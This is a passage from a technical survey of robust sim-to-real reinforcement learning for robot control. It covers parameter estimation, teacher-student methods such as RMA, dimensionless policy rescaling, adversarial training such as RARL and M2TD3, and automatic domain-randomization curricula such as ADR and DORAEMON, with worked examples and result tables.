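Yu and colleagues' first version performed badly because φ, the parameter estimator, had trained only on motion produced when the policy was given the correct parameters. In use, a wrong estimate led to a poor action and unfamiliar motion, which made the next estimate worse. They fixed this by running the policy on φ's own estimates, labelling the resulting motion with the true parameters, and retraining φ. After three to five rounds, the policy performed nearly as well as it did when given the true values.

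In another test, a simulated hopper moved along a track with a friction coefficient of 0.9 everywhere except between 20 and 30 metres. The policy with its friction input fixed at 0.9 did worse than the combined system, which detected the change even though friction never varied within a training episode.

### A recurrent policy with a privileged critic

Explicit identification requires choosing which parameters to estimate. Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) avoided this choice in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*. They varied 95 parameters of a simulated robot arm that pushes a puck to a target. Their policy contains an LSTM, a recurrent network that updates an internal memory at each step from the current state and the previous action. Training adjusts this memory only to improve the return, so it need not represent mass or friction explicitly.

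The simulator's true parameters go instead to the critic, a second network that predicts the return, which helps the training algorithm judge whether an action was better or worse than expected. Without the parameters, the critic could attribute the effect of a heavy puck to a bad action. Only training uses the critic, so the finished policy does not need the true values.

Such a critic is called privileged. According to *A Theoretical Justification for Asymmetric Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025), a critic that uses only the true state can bias the policy's updates, and giving it the history as well avoids this bias. Peng and colleagues' critic received the parameters and also had its own memory. *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* (2025) shows that a critic can also use only part of the hidden state without biasing the updates.

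The table compares four kinds of policy in simulation, each over 100 episodes with random parameters.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| LSTM, trained on random parameters | 91% |
| No LSTM, but the last eight states and actions as input | 87% |
| No memory, trained on random parameters | 83% |
| No memory, trained on fixed parameters | 51% |

Randomizing the parameters accounts for most of the improvement. Memory adds 8 percentage points, which is about 1.7 standard errors with 100 episodes per policy, so the simulation result alone is weak evidence that memory helps. Memory made a larger difference on the real arm.

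### Teacher and student

Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *RMA*, introduced Rapid Motor Adaptation, which trains a walking policy for a four-legged robot in two phases.

In the first phase, a teacher receives the true parameters, 17 numbers that include payload, friction and the strength of each motor. Its encoder compresses them into a vector z of eight numbers, which the policy receives along with the robot's state and previous action. Reinforcement learning trains the encoder and policy together.

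In the second phase, a student network learns to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions, covering half a second. It trains on data collected while the policy walks using the student's own imperfect estimates, the same remedy Yu and colleagues used. The policy's weights do not change.

The student estimates z rather than the parameters because z only has to capture what matters for the robot's actions. If two combinations of parameters require the same behaviour, they can share a z. The two boxes above are an example, as long as the robot keeps pushing with 10 N.

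Kumar and colleagues tested the policies in simulation on slightly wider parameter ranges than in training, such as payloads of up to 7 kg instead of 6 kg. The parameters changed about once per second. Each reported result is an average over three seeds, with 1,000 episodes per seed.

| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Teacher with the true parameters | 76.2% |
| RMA student | 73.5% |
| Memoryless policy trained on random parameters | 62.4% |
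| Policy with estimates of the 17 raw numbers | 56.5% |
| Teacher's policy without the student's estimates | 52.1% |

The student closed about 80% of the gap between the memoryless policy and the teacher. Estimating the raw parameters worked worse than using no estimate, so what the policy estimates matters as much as whether it has memory. Kumar and colleagues also tried feeding the whole history directly into one policy, which produced unnatural gaits and poor performance.

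Slides from a Stanford robot-learning course (2026) describe a one-stage alternative used in FALCON, a humanoid controller. The policy receives the current sensor readings and a four-step history. The critic also receives the body's velocity and the force on the hands, so no separate teacher is needed.

### When a student cannot copy its teacher

If two situations look identical to the student but the teacher acts differently in them, training cannot make the student match the teacher in both. *RAIL* (Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork, 2026) calls the resulting loss an irreducible imitation gap.

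A teacher that receives the mass of a box can push correctly straight away, so it never makes a test push. A student that is not given the mass, and is trained to copy the teacher's actions with the smallest squared error, starts each episode with an average of the pushes for heavy and light boxes and never learns to test the box first. In the RMA experiment this evidently did little harm, since the student came within three percentage points of the teacher.

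Mammadov and colleagues address the imitation gap while the teacher is still learning. Two encoders map the teacher's and the student's observations to a shared representation, and the teacher's policy acts only on this representation. The policy's reinforcement-learning updates cannot change the encoders, because those updates would otherwise let information that only the teacher has into the shared representation. The method reduced the imitation gap without further reinforcement learning for the student.

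*Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026) uses a simpler remedy, giving the privileged information only to the teacher's critic. This makes the teacher weaker than it could be, but the student can copy it. *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026) keeps the teacher's dynamics encoder and inertia estimator frozen while the student learns to use a depth camera. Training all these parts together prevented the student from copying the teacher.

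### How much an estimate helps

Iannotta, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Context Bridge the Reality Gap?*, used a simulated pendulum to compare policies with and without an estimate of the parameters. Each varied parameter ranged from 0.1 to 2 times its standard value. The table gives mean returns over ten seeds, and values closer to zero are better. The estimator in the middle column is a transformer trained to improve the policy's return.

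| Varied parameters | No estimate | Estimate | True parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | −175 | −165 | −148 |
| Length | −348 | −221 | −160 |
| Gravity, length and mass | −575 | −382 | −384 |

When only the mass varied, even the true value helped little. The estimate was much more useful when the length varied.

How much an estimator helps also depends on what it is trained to predict. In a simulated task of pushing a box with varying mass, friction and centre of mass, a policy without an estimate succeeded in 68% of episodes. The success rate was 67% with an estimator trained to predict the true parameters, 78% with one trained to help predict the next state, and 95% when the policy was given the true parameters. These averages come from only three seeds.

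In *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison on the standard MuJoCo bodies. Their method, LDG, trains an encoder to give similar codes to stretches of motion with the same parameters and different codes to stretches with different parameters. The training data must indicate which stretches share parameters, but not the parameter values. The table shows mean returns over five sets of parameters within the training range.

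| Body | Random parameters, no memory | RMA | LDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,767 | 1,678 | 3,239 |
| Walker | 3,170 | 3,194 | 4,884 |
| Half cheetah | 4,266 | 6,636 | 5,799 |
| Ant | 4,730 | 4,108 | 5,184 |

RMA clearly beat the memoryless policy only on the half cheetah. LDG beat the memoryless policy on all four bodies, though only slightly on the ant. Xu and colleagues suspect that LDG lost to RMA on the half cheetah because its smooth codes dampen the fast, forceful reactions that body needs.

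Another approach is to measure how uncertain the estimates of the physical parameters are. *Phys2Real* (2025) trains ten networks to estimate the parameters from the last ten steps and combines their estimates with those of a vision-language model.

### Rescaling a policy when the parameters are known

A policy can handle some changes without new training once the parameters are known. For example, multiplying every force by four makes a 4 kg block on the rail move exactly like a 1 kg one, provided the motor can push four times as hard.

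Buckingham's Pi theorem states that a law relating n quantities built from mass, length and time can normally be rewritten in terms of n − 3 dimensionless combinations. Two systems with the same values of these combinations are dynamically similar, meaning that they behave identically apart from scale. *Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) showed that a policy transfers exactly between such systems if its inputs and outputs are rescaled.

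Pascoa, Lalonde and Girard (2025), in *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem*, applied this to policies that had already been trained. For a pendulum with mass m, length l, angle θ and angular velocity θ′, the rescaled torque is

τ = (m₁·l₁·g₁ / (m₀·l₀·g₀)) · π(θ, θ′·√(l₁·g₀ / (l₀·g₁)))

where 0 marks the original pendulum and 1 the new one. Their original pendulum has a mass of 1 kg, a length of 2 m and a maximum torque of 8 N·m. Suppose the new one has a mass of 3 kg and a length of 0.5 m. It swings twice as fast, so the formula halves the measured angular velocity before passing it to the policy. It then multiplies the policy's torque by 0.75. For exact transfer, the new motor's limit must be 6 N·m, which is the same fraction of m·g·l as before. The episode length, the control time step and the weights in the reward must also scale.

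Pascoa and colleagues tested policies on pendulums with a tenth to ten times the original mass and length, and on half cheetahs with half to twice the original mass and leg length. On dynamically similar systems, the rescaled policies matched their original performance. When the torque limit or the cheetah's body length made the systems dissimilar, rescaled policies still worked over a wider range of systems than unscaled ones. The same pattern held on a physical pendulum.

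In these tests, a half cheetah with twice the mass also had twice the motor strength, joint stiffness and damping. A standard mass sweep leaves the motors unchanged, so the heavier bodies are not dynamically similar to the original. Rescaling also cannot compensate for a change in friction, because the friction coefficient is already dimensionless and systems with different coefficients are never dynamically similar.

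*Improving Controller Generalization with Dimensionless Markov Decision Processes* (2025) uses dimensionless observations from the start of training. Pascoa and colleagues report that this makes the policy more robust to changed parameters than ordinary training does. They also propose studying an estimator for real robots, where the parameters may be unknown or change during use.

### Where inference fails

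Parameter estimates can be badly wrong outside the training range. Xu and colleagues tested hoppers with half and twice the nominal mass, both outside that range. The table gives mean returns over five seeds.

| Mass | No memory | True parameters | RMA estimate | LDG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 778 | 625 | 3,092 | 3,154 |
| Nominal | 3,011 | 2,545 | 3,102 | 3,434 |
| Double | 809 | 2,747 | 563 | 1,349 |

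At double the mass, RMA's policy did well with the true parameters and badly with the estimate, so the estimate was at fault. At half the mass, it did well with the estimate and badly with the true parameters. A correct value that the policy never saw in training can apparently do more harm than a wrong value that it did see. Yu and colleagues found something similar when they trained a policy on poles of 0.2 to 0.8 m and tested it on poles of up to 1.4 m with heavier weights attached. The policy did better with estimated parameters than with the true ones.

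Some physical changes don't show up in a policy's history until it is too late to prepare for them. A robot that has not slipped cannot tell how much more friction the ground could provide, so if it steps onto ice, the first evidence is the slip. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) criticizes history-based methods for this reason, arguing that they struggle to recover the underlying physics when disturbances are severe, and so react to disturbances instead of anticipating them.

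Detecting a change may also not be enough to restore performance. Xu and colleagues disabled one of the walker's motors after 200 steps. LDG earned a total reward of 952 over the remaining 800 steps, more than any other method in the comparison, but at its normal rate it would have earned about 4,300.

A robot can also fall before the estimator has a full history. RMA's history covers half a second, in which an object in free fall drops 1.2 m. Iannotta and colleagues found that shorter histories often worked slightly better, and suggest this is because the policy spends fewer steps acting on incomplete information. With one of their estimators, the pendulum's return fell from −391 with ten transitions to −432 with thirty. But a very short history contains too little evidence. On the walker and the ant, Xu and colleagues got the best results with 50 steps, while 10 steps made training unstable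 or less successful and 70 diluted the most recent evidence.

*Scouting the Dynamics Gap* (2026) describes a method that instead gathers evidence over several attempts. For example, after three failed attempts to open a door, the method updates its belief about how the door moves and passes that belief to the policy for the next attempt. Like RL², which uses a practice episode, this is not strict zero-shot transfer.

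## Training against an adversary that applies forces or picks the parameters

Adversarial training prepares a policy to withstand bad conditions without identifying them. During training, an adversary pushes on the body or chooses its physical parameters to lower the policy's return. The adversary is discarded after training. A policy that instead infers the parameters from its own motion can respond to a change only after the change shows up in that motion. Test returns below are undiscounted.

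### Why a force can stand in for a wrong mass

Suppose the simulator gives the block on the rail a mass of m, but its true mass is m + Δm. When the controller pushes with force u, the true acceleration a satisfies

(m + Δm)·a = u

Moving the error to the other side gives

m·a = u − Δm·a

This is the equation for a block of mass m with an extra force of −Δm·a acting on it. A simulator with the wrong mass would therefore produce the right motion if it also applied this force to the block. Pinto and colleagues built RARL, their 2017 adversarial method, on this idea from control theory. They also describe high friction as an extra force that acts against the motion at the points of contact.

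An adversary limited to a force F can imitate a mass error Δm only while |Δm·a| stays below F. Since a = u/(m + Δm), the adversary needs a force of |u|·|Δm|/(m + Δm). The table applies this formula to the controller from the first section (k = 100 N/m, d = 20 N·s/m), which suits a 1 kg block. The block starts at rest 1 m from its target, where the controller applies its largest force, 100 N.

| True mass | Extra force needed at the start |
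|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 100 N |
| 1.1 kg | 9 N |
| 2 kg | 50 N |
| 4 kg | 75 N |
| 9 kg | 89 N |

A limit of 50 N covers true masses from 0.67 to 2 kg, but a limit of 10 N covers only 0.91 to 1.11 kg. The range also narrows when the controller pushes harder. If the block starts 2 m away, the controller's force doubles, and 50 N covers only 0.8 to 1.33 kg.

On a walking robot, the force also has to act in the right place. An extra 1 kg in the torso adds 9.8 N of weight there, even when the robot stands still. Lower friction changes the forces at the feet. If a 10 kg robot slips on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.8, the friction force on its feet is about 39 N lower.

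An adversary can also apply forces that no error in mass could produce, such as a forward push at one step and a backward push at the next. A policy that withstands every force up to F is safe against the mass errors that F covers, but it may therefore be more cautious than those errors require.

### The game and the alternating updates

RARL is a zero-sum game. At each step, the policy and the adversary both observe the state. The policy chooses motor torques and the adversary chooses forces. The policy receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. With π for the policy and ν for the adversary, the aim is

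max over π, min over ν: E [ Σ r(s, a, f) ]

where a is the policy's action and f the adversary's force. Training proceeds as follows.

1. Give both networks random weights.
2. Hold the adversary fixed, run episodes with both players, and update the policy to raise the return. Repeat this for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed and update the adversary to lower the return, again for a set number of rounds.
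4. Go back to step 2.

Pinto and colleagues trained both players with TRPO, for 100 iterations on the inverted pendulum and 500 on the other bodies. They kept training the adversary throughout because a policy could learn to exploit a fixed adversary. They chose by hand where the adversary's forces act.

| Body | Where the adversary pushes |
|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | centre of the pole |
| Half cheetah | torso and both feet |
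| Hopper | foot |
| Walker | both feet |

The adversaries learned sensible attacks. When the cart stood still and the pole leaned, the adversary pushed the pole further over. When the hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity and reduced friction.

However, the derivation does not fully explain RARL's results. The hopper's policy also did better than the TRPO baseline in tests with a changed torso mass, although its adversary pushed only on the foot. No force on the foot can exactly reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. The policy may have learned a steadier gait.

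### The force limit

The main quantity to tune in RARL is the adversary's maximum force. Setting it to zero gives ordinary training. If it is too high, learning becomes unstable, and an extremely strong adversary can always prevent the policy from completing the task. Pinto and colleagues compare the maximum force to the fraction of worst episodes that EPOpt uses, since a stronger adversary makes training concentrate on worse outcomes.

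Recent methods still set the limit on the adversary's force separately for each task. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a maximum of 1.0 for the walker, hopper and half cheetah but 0.005 for the cart and pole. They lower the limit on sensitive tasks so that the policy does not collapse completely. *UACER* (2025) also tunes the force for each task and caps it for the same reason.

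The derivation suggests that an engineer could get a starting estimate of the adversary's force by running an ordinary policy, recording the accelerations, and multiplying them by the largest expected mass error. This estimate is rough because the policy's motion changes during adversarial training.

### M2TD3: an adversary that picks parameters

If the uncertainty set is known, the adversary can choose the physical parameters directly, with no need to translate them into forces. This is how M2TD3, the method of Tanabe and colleagues, works. Its objective is

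max over π, min over ξ in the uncertainty set: J(π, ξ)

The parameters stay fixed within an episode. The method depends on a critic Q(s, a, ξ), which predicts the discounted return after action a in state s under parameters ξ. Because ξ is an input, the algorithm can calculate, without running new episodes, how a small change in friction would alter the predicted return. Each round of training has four parts.

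1. Draw ξ for an episode, run the policy, and store ξ with every recorded step.
2. Train the critic on the stored steps.
3. Among several candidate values of ξ, find the one with the lowest predicted return.
4. Adjust the policy to raise that return and, at the same time, move the candidate in the direction that lowers it.

This is a privileged critic, so the finished policy does not need ξ.

Tanabe and colleagues kept five candidate settings because the worst setting can change as the policy improves. On the half cheetah, the worst friction moved among 0.1, 0.5 and 4.0 during training. The algorithm replaces a candidate with a random one if the candidate comes too close to another or is rarely the worst. In an ablation on the inverted pendulum, the worst-case return was 577 with one candidate, 822 with five and 907 with ten. These are averages over ten runs with standard errors of about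 90 to 130, so the benefit of going from five candidates to ten is uncertain.

M2TD3 had a higher worst-case return than domain randomization on 13 of 19 tasks, but a lower mean return on 13. M2TD3's approach also had a higher worst-case return on all 19 tasks than a version of RARL that picks parameters, when both used DDPG, a predecessor of TD3, as the base algorithm.

M2TD3 did worse on two tasks with smaller uncertainty sets. On the hopper with friction from 0.1 to 2.0, its worst-case return was 2,880, compared with 3,420 for domain randomization and 2,840 for plain TD3 trained at nominal friction. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that the max-min optimization found a poor solution. When a policy performs similarly across the set, raising its average return is likely to raise its worst-case return too, and the average is easier to optimize.

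### A rerun of the force game

Tanabe and colleagues also adapted M2TD3 to an adversary that applies forces and ran it on the tasks from the RARL study. They trained five policies per method, then trained three new adversaries against each finished policy and recorded the lowest return. The table shows the averages.

| Body | Plain TD3 | RARL with TD3 | M2TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half cheetah | 10,200 | 10,000 | 10,700 |
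| Hopper | 500 | 820 | 2,640 |
| Inverted pendulum | 30 | 40 | 830 |
| Swimmer | 96 | 80 | 114 |
| Walker | 3,740 | 3,110 | 4,260 |

RARL did worse than plain TD3 on three of the five bodies, even though it had trained against this kind of attack. M2TD3 led on all five, but its lead over plain TD3 exceeded two standard errors only on the hopper and the pendulum.

The rerun also included RARL with TRPO, as in the original study. Without any disturbance, the hopper earned 290 on average and the walker 320. The best policies of Pinto and colleagues had earned 3,590 and 5,854. Part of this gap comes from comparing averages with best runs, and TRPO may have needed more than the rerun's two million training steps. The comparison still suggests that RARL's original results are hard to reproduce.

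### NR-MDP: disturbing the actions

Another variant lets the adversary interfere with the motors. In the noisy action robust Markov decision process (NR-MDP), which Tessler and colleagues proposed in 2019, the robot carries out a mixture of two actions:

action = (1 − β)·a_policy + β·a_adversary

The share β replaces the force limit. Curi and colleagues consider this setting useful for changes in the actuators, such as worn tyres or wrong tyre pressure in a braking system.

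For the block on the rail, training against this adversary also covers some mass errors. If the adversary always chooses the opposite of the policy's force, the block receives only 1 − 2β of the intended force and accelerates like a heavier block. At β = 0.1, a 1 kg block can behave as if its mass were up to 1.25 kg. The equivalence is much less exact for a robot with many joints, because a heavier torso does not have the same effect as weakening every motor by the same proportion.

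### Why the updates can diverge

Alternating updates can fail even on very simple problems. Tanabe and colleagues give an example of the form

f(x, y) = y² − x² + c·x·y

where one player chooses x to maximize f and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. With c = 4, the best reply to y is x = 2y, and the best reply to x is y = −2x. Starting from y = 1, the players choose x = 2, y = −4, x = −8 and y = 16, moving further from the solution each time. M2TD3 changes both sides together in small steps, which avoids the problem in this example.

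Zhang, Hu and Başar (2020), in *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, studied the same problem in linear systems with quadratic costs. One of their examples has a single state x:

next x = 2.7·x − 0.45·u − 0.15·w

The policy sets u = −K·x and the adversary sets w = −L·x, so each step multiplies the state x by 2.7 + 0.45·K + 0.15·L. The system is stable if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The policy tries to minimize the sum of x² + u² − 2.07·w² over all steps, and the adversary tries to maximize it. The last term penalizes the adversary for using force. At the equilibrium, K is about −5.5, L is about 0.88, and the factor is 0.36.

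Training can miss this equilibrium in two ways. If it starts at K = −4.6, the factor without an adversary is 0.63 and the system is stable. But the adversary can keep raising its payoff by increasing L, and once L passes 2.47 the state grows without limit.

With a more cautious start at K = −6.6, the system stays stable through the adversary's first turn, which ends at L = −2.56 with a factor of −0.65. Training then fails when the policy updates against this fixed adversary, because the penalty on the adversary's force now subtracts about 13.6·x² from the policy's cost at every step. The policy can therefore lower its cost without limit by letting the state shrink more and more slowly, so its updates move it towards instability.

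Zhang and colleagues proved convergence for a different scheme, in which the adversary trains to its best response before each small policy step. The initial policy must be stable against its own worst adversary. If it is not, the researchers first adjust it to reduce the effect of disturbances on the system. After this adjustment, the example that started at K = −4.6 converged to the equilibrium.

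These failures occurred with exact gradients and no neural networks, so they were not caused by noisy data or poor function approximation. However, RARL caps the adversary's force and does not penalize its use, so the second failure does not directly apply to the hopper or the walker.

### An adversary that settles on one mass

Training can also converge to a policy with little robustness. Curi and colleagues observed this on the inverted pendulum with an adversary that chose the mass. The adversary quickly picked a small mass and never changed it, so the policy learned to balance a pendulum of that mass and did poorly with others.

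This happened in a simplified version of RH-UCRL, not in RARL. RH-UCRL learns a model of the dynamics and estimates how uncertain the model's predictions are. It chooses the policy using the most favourable predictions within this uncertainty and the adversary using the least favourable. Both therefore try options whose effects are still uncertain. In the simplified version, the adversary used average predictions, so uncertainty did not lead it to explore other masses. With the full method, returns stayed nearly constant across the tested masses on every body except the walker.

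Curi and colleagues also tested policies against forces from newly trained adversaries. On the inverted pendulum, only RH-UCRL produced a robust policy. RARL generally did poorly on the test bodies, but it had only 1,000 training episodes. The result shows that RARL needs a lot of data, but it is weaker evidence about how well RARL performs when it has enough.

### An adversary that causes too many falls

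A strong adversary can also leave the policy with little to learn from. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (2022) points out that on systems that are hard to stabilize, a powerful attack is easier to learn than a stable controller. Training against too strong an adversary can then make the final policy less robust.

Wu and colleagues observed the problem on a simulated walker. Under RARL, many of the recorded training states had a low torso, poor balance and almost no forward speed. Their method, RACER, therefore gives the adversary the reward

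r_adversary = −(r + R(s))

where R(s) is larger when the robot is closer to falling, for example when its torso drops below a set height. The adversary loses reward in such states, which discourages it from simply knocking the robot over. RACER also penalizes large disagreements between the two critics that SAC uses to predict returns.

The researchers varied mass, friction and damping without an adversary, and RACER had the highest average return on all four tasks. They also tested finished policies against newly trained adversaries. The table compares RACER with the best other adversarial method on each task, showing means and standard deviations over five seeds.

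| Task | RACER | Best other adversarial method |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, running | 300 ± 47 | 258 ± 50 |
| Hopper, standing | 190 ± 191 | 153 ± 112 |
| Half cheetah, running | 310 ± 27 | 293 ± 42 |
| Cart and pole, balancing | 498.5 ± 0.3 | 498.3 ± 0.6 |

Each lead is smaller than one standard deviation, so five seeds are too few to establish an advantage in this test. RACER also keeps the force limit that must be set by hand for each task, and adds hand-set thresholds for what counts as a risky height, speed or angle.

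### The cost in average return

A common objection to worst-case training is that it sacrifices ordinary performance for rare conditions. M2TD3's results on the half cheetah with friction from 0.1 to 4.0 support this objection. Its mean return was 3,890, about a third lower than the 5,930 for domain randomization, and its worst-case return was no better (3,140 against 3,190).

Defenders reply that training against an adversary often lowers average return only slightly and can even raise it. M2TD3's mean returns matched or exceeded those of domain randomization in several hopper and walker tasks. Pinto and colleagues found that RARL raised the average return on four tasks even at nominal parameters with no disturbance. Curi and colleagues report a similar effect and attribute it to better exploration. The method in *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* also matched or exceeded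 its baselines at nominal parameters on five MuJoCo tasks.

These results show that current training is imperfect, but they do not remove the trade-off. Domain randomization aims to maximize the mean return over the training range, so if M2TD3 beats it on the mean, domain randomization has not found its optimum. Likewise, if domain randomization wins in the worst case, M2TD3 has not found its own optimum. If both were optimized better, worst-case training could at best match the highest possible mean. How far it would fall short depends on the task. On the block, for example, a controller tuned for 9 kg is slow at 1 kg however well it is trained.

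Some methods therefore let engineers choose a point between the two objectives. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* replaces the average value V of the possible next states with a soft minimum:

−(1/η) · log E [ exp(−η·V) ]

As η approaches zero, this becomes the ordinary average, and as η grows, it approaches the minimum. For two equally likely outcomes worth 100 and 200, it gives 138 at η = 0.01 and 107 at η = 0.1. The method also trains on simulators with different physical parameters and gives more weight to the ones where the policy does badly. Its reported results under changed dynamics are better than those of other robust methods.

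A network sets η during training, but engineers must still choose two limits, or budgets, for how far the method may shift probability towards bad outcomes and how far it may shift weight towards difficult simulators. As with RARL's force limit, larger budgets give more protection but risk an overly cautious policy.

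## Widening the range of parameters as the policy improves

Domain randomization needs a parameter range, and adversarial training needs a limit on the adversary. Engineers usually choose both before training, when they do not yet know what the policy can learn to handle. They can instead start with almost no variation in the physical parameters and add more as long as the policy keeps succeeding. This is a curriculum, a sequence of environments whose difficulty changes as learning proceeds. Returns below are undiscounted.

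### Automatic Domain Randomization

OpenAI introduced Automatic Domain Randomization (ADR) in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019), which gives each parameter its own uniform range. At first, both ends of each range equal the value calibrated on the real robot, so the policy trains in a single environment. The algorithm then repeatedly adjusts each end separately.

1. Pick one parameter at random, and pick the lower or upper end of its range with equal probability.
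2. Set the parameter to that end and draw all the others from their current ranges.
3. Run an episode and store the policy's score for that end.
4. Once an end has 240 scores, average them and clear the store. If the average is 20 or more, move the end outwards by a fixed step. If it is 10 or less, move the end inwards. Otherwise, leave it in place.

The score is the number of goals the hand reaches in one episode, up to 50. A goal might be to turn a block to a requested orientation. Half of all episodes test the ends of ranges in this way, and the other half draw every parameter from its current range. The policy learns from both.

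Widening is slow when there are many parameters. OpenAI wrote sliding friction as its default value times e^λ and moved λ in steps of 0.02, so each step changes the friction limit by about 2%. Raising the upper limit to 2.7 times the default takes 50 steps, or 12,000 test episodes. With 17 parameters there are 34 limits, and moving each by one step takes 8,160 test episodes and about as many ordinary ones.

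The test at the edge can also be misleading. An average of 20 goals may mean that 40% of episodes reach all 50 goals and 60% reach none. ADR would then widen the range even though most episodes at its edge fail. ADR also rarely tests combinations of extremes, because it sets only one parameter at a time to its limit. With ten parameters, the chance that the other nine all fall in the hardest tenth of their ranges is one in a billion.

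ADR can also set the strength of an artificial disturbance, whereas in adversarial methods such as RARL the engineer sets it. OpenAI mixed the policy's action with the output of a second network and used ADR to raise the second network's share. They tried training this network as an adversary, but networks with random weights, redrawn for every episode, gave better transfer between simulated environments. OpenAI attributes this to random networks producing more varied disturbances than a trained adversary.

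### Growing and fixed ranges in simulation

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* first tested ADR on turning a block in a simulated hand. The test environments used ranges that OpenAI had tuned by hand in earlier work, and the paper compared ADR with a policy trained on those ranges. The table shows averages over 500 episodes. "Typical width" is the geometric mean of the widths of all ranges, in units of λ.

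| Training | Time | Typical width | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-tuned ranges | 13.8 days | at most 0.71 | 42.5 |
| ADR, early | 0.6 days | 0.41 | 21.0 |
| ADR, middle | 4.4 days | 0.87 | 34.4 |
| ADR, late | 13.8 days | 1.13 | 40.5 |
| ADR, longer and on more computers | – | 1.48 | 46.7 |

For sliding friction, a width of 1.13 means the highest value is about three times the lowest. With the same training time, a policy trained with ADR came within two goals of one trained directly on the test ranges. Because the ranges widened as training time increased, the rows for ADR do not separate the effect of wider ranges from that of longer training.

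A second experiment did separate them. OpenAI trained new policies from scratch on four fixed sets of ranges, taken from different stages of an ADR run, and compared them with a policy whose ranges grew during training. The policy with growing ranges performed well much sooner than any of the others, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. A later section compares possible explanations for this gain.

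### LSDR: fitting the range to what the policy can solve

Mozifian, Gamboa Higuera and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Domain Randomization Distributions for Training Robust Locomotion Policies*, took a different approach with LSDR (Learning the Sweet-spot Distribution Range). LSDR starts from a reference distribution u, a deliberately wide guess that may include impossible settings. It then adjusts the training distribution p to

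maximize E_{ξ∼u} [ J(π, ξ) · log p(ξ) ] − c · KL(u ‖ p)

The first term favours parameters where the policy earns a high return. The second uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, to keep p from shrinking to a few easy environments. The constant c balances the two terms.

Collecting the terms that contain p shows what LSDR aims for. If p can take any shape and J + c is positive everywhere, the best choice is

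p(ξ) ∝ u(ξ) · (J(π, ξ) + c)

If the policy earns a scaled return of 1 in solvable environments and 0 in impossible ones, and c is 0.5, solvable environments become three times as likely as impossible ones, relative to the reference distribution. If half the reference range is impossible, a quarter of training still takes place in impossible environments.

On the hopper, LSDR narrowed the density range from a reference of 10–5,000 to about 400–4,000. The learned ranges closely matched the settings in which a policy trained from scratch could succeed. Seven repeats of an experiment on torso size gave nearly the same range. Mozifian and colleagues gave their policy the true parameters and fine-tuned it in the test environments, so their final results are not purely zero-shot.

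LSDR's main drawback is that it has to run extra episodes every time it updates the distribution, because the update needs returns from the whole reference range, including regions where the policy rarely trains.

### DORAEMON's objective

Tiboni and colleagues designed DORAEMON (Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization) to widen the distribution using only the episodes that training produces anyway. Engineers first define what counts as success in an episode, for example a return above some threshold or a box that ends up within 3 cm of its target. DORAEMON then looks for a policy π and a training distribution p that

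maximize H(p) subject to P(success | π, p) ≥ α

where α is the required success rate during training and

H(p) = −E_{ξ∼p} [ log p(ξ) ]

is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread. A uniform range of width w has entropy log w, and the entropies of independent parameters add up.

Doubling the width of any uniform range adds log 2, or about 0.69, to the entropy, however much that parameter affects the robot. DORAEMON may therefore widen the ranges of harmless parameters first, because this raises entropy without lowering the success rate. A high final entropy does not guarantee wide variation in the parameters that affect the robot most.

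### One update of the distribution

DORAEMON alternates between training the policy and widening the distribution.

1. Draw K sets of parameters from the current distribution p and run one episode with each.
2. Update the policy with an ordinary algorithm. Tiboni and colleagues used SAC.
3. Find the distribution p_new with the highest entropy that keeps the estimated success rate at α or above and satisfies KL(p_new ‖ p) ≤ ε.
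4. Use p_new in the next round.

The limit ε prevents abrupt jumps. The success rate under p_new has to be an estimate because no episodes from p_new exist yet. DORAEMON gets it by reweighting the episodes it already has, a technique called importance sampling:

Ĝ(p_new) = (1/K) · Σₖ [ p_new(ξₖ) / p(ξₖ) ] · σₖ

where σₖ is 1 if episode k succeeded and 0 if it failed. An episode counts for more if its parameters would be more common under the new distribution.

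Suppose a robot runs 80 episodes on dry floors, with 76 successes, and 20 on slippery floors, with 6 successes. Its success rate is 82%. If the new distribution had 60% dry and 40% slippery floors, each dry episode would get a weight of 60/80 = 0.75 and each slippery one a weight of 40/20 = 2. The estimated success rate would be

(0.75 · 76 + 2 · 6) / 100 = 69%

With α = 0.7, this change would be too large, and slippery floors could make up at most 38% of episodes. With α = 0.5, DORAEMON could reach an even split, which has the highest entropy and an estimated success rate of 62.5%. This would take several updates, because a step limit of ε = 0.05 lets the share of slippery floors rise from 20% to only about a third in the first update.

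The estimate becomes less reliable as the weights grow. If the robot had by luck succeeded in 10 of the 20 slippery episodes, the estimate for the 60/40 split would have been 77% instead of 69%.

### Retreating when too many episodes fail

An optimistic estimate of the success rate can lead DORAEMON to widen the distribution too far, so that the actual rate drops below α. DORAEMON then ignores entropy and first solves a backup problem, finding the distribution with the highest estimated success rate within the step limit ε. If that estimate is still below α, DORAEMON adopts the distribution and collects new episodes. Otherwise, it resumes the search for higher entropy from there.

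The distribution can therefore narrow again. In one run on the walker, its entropy reached 9.93 after 5 million training steps and had fallen to 8.46 after 15 million. If the drop were spread evenly over the 13 parameters, each range would narrow by about 11%.

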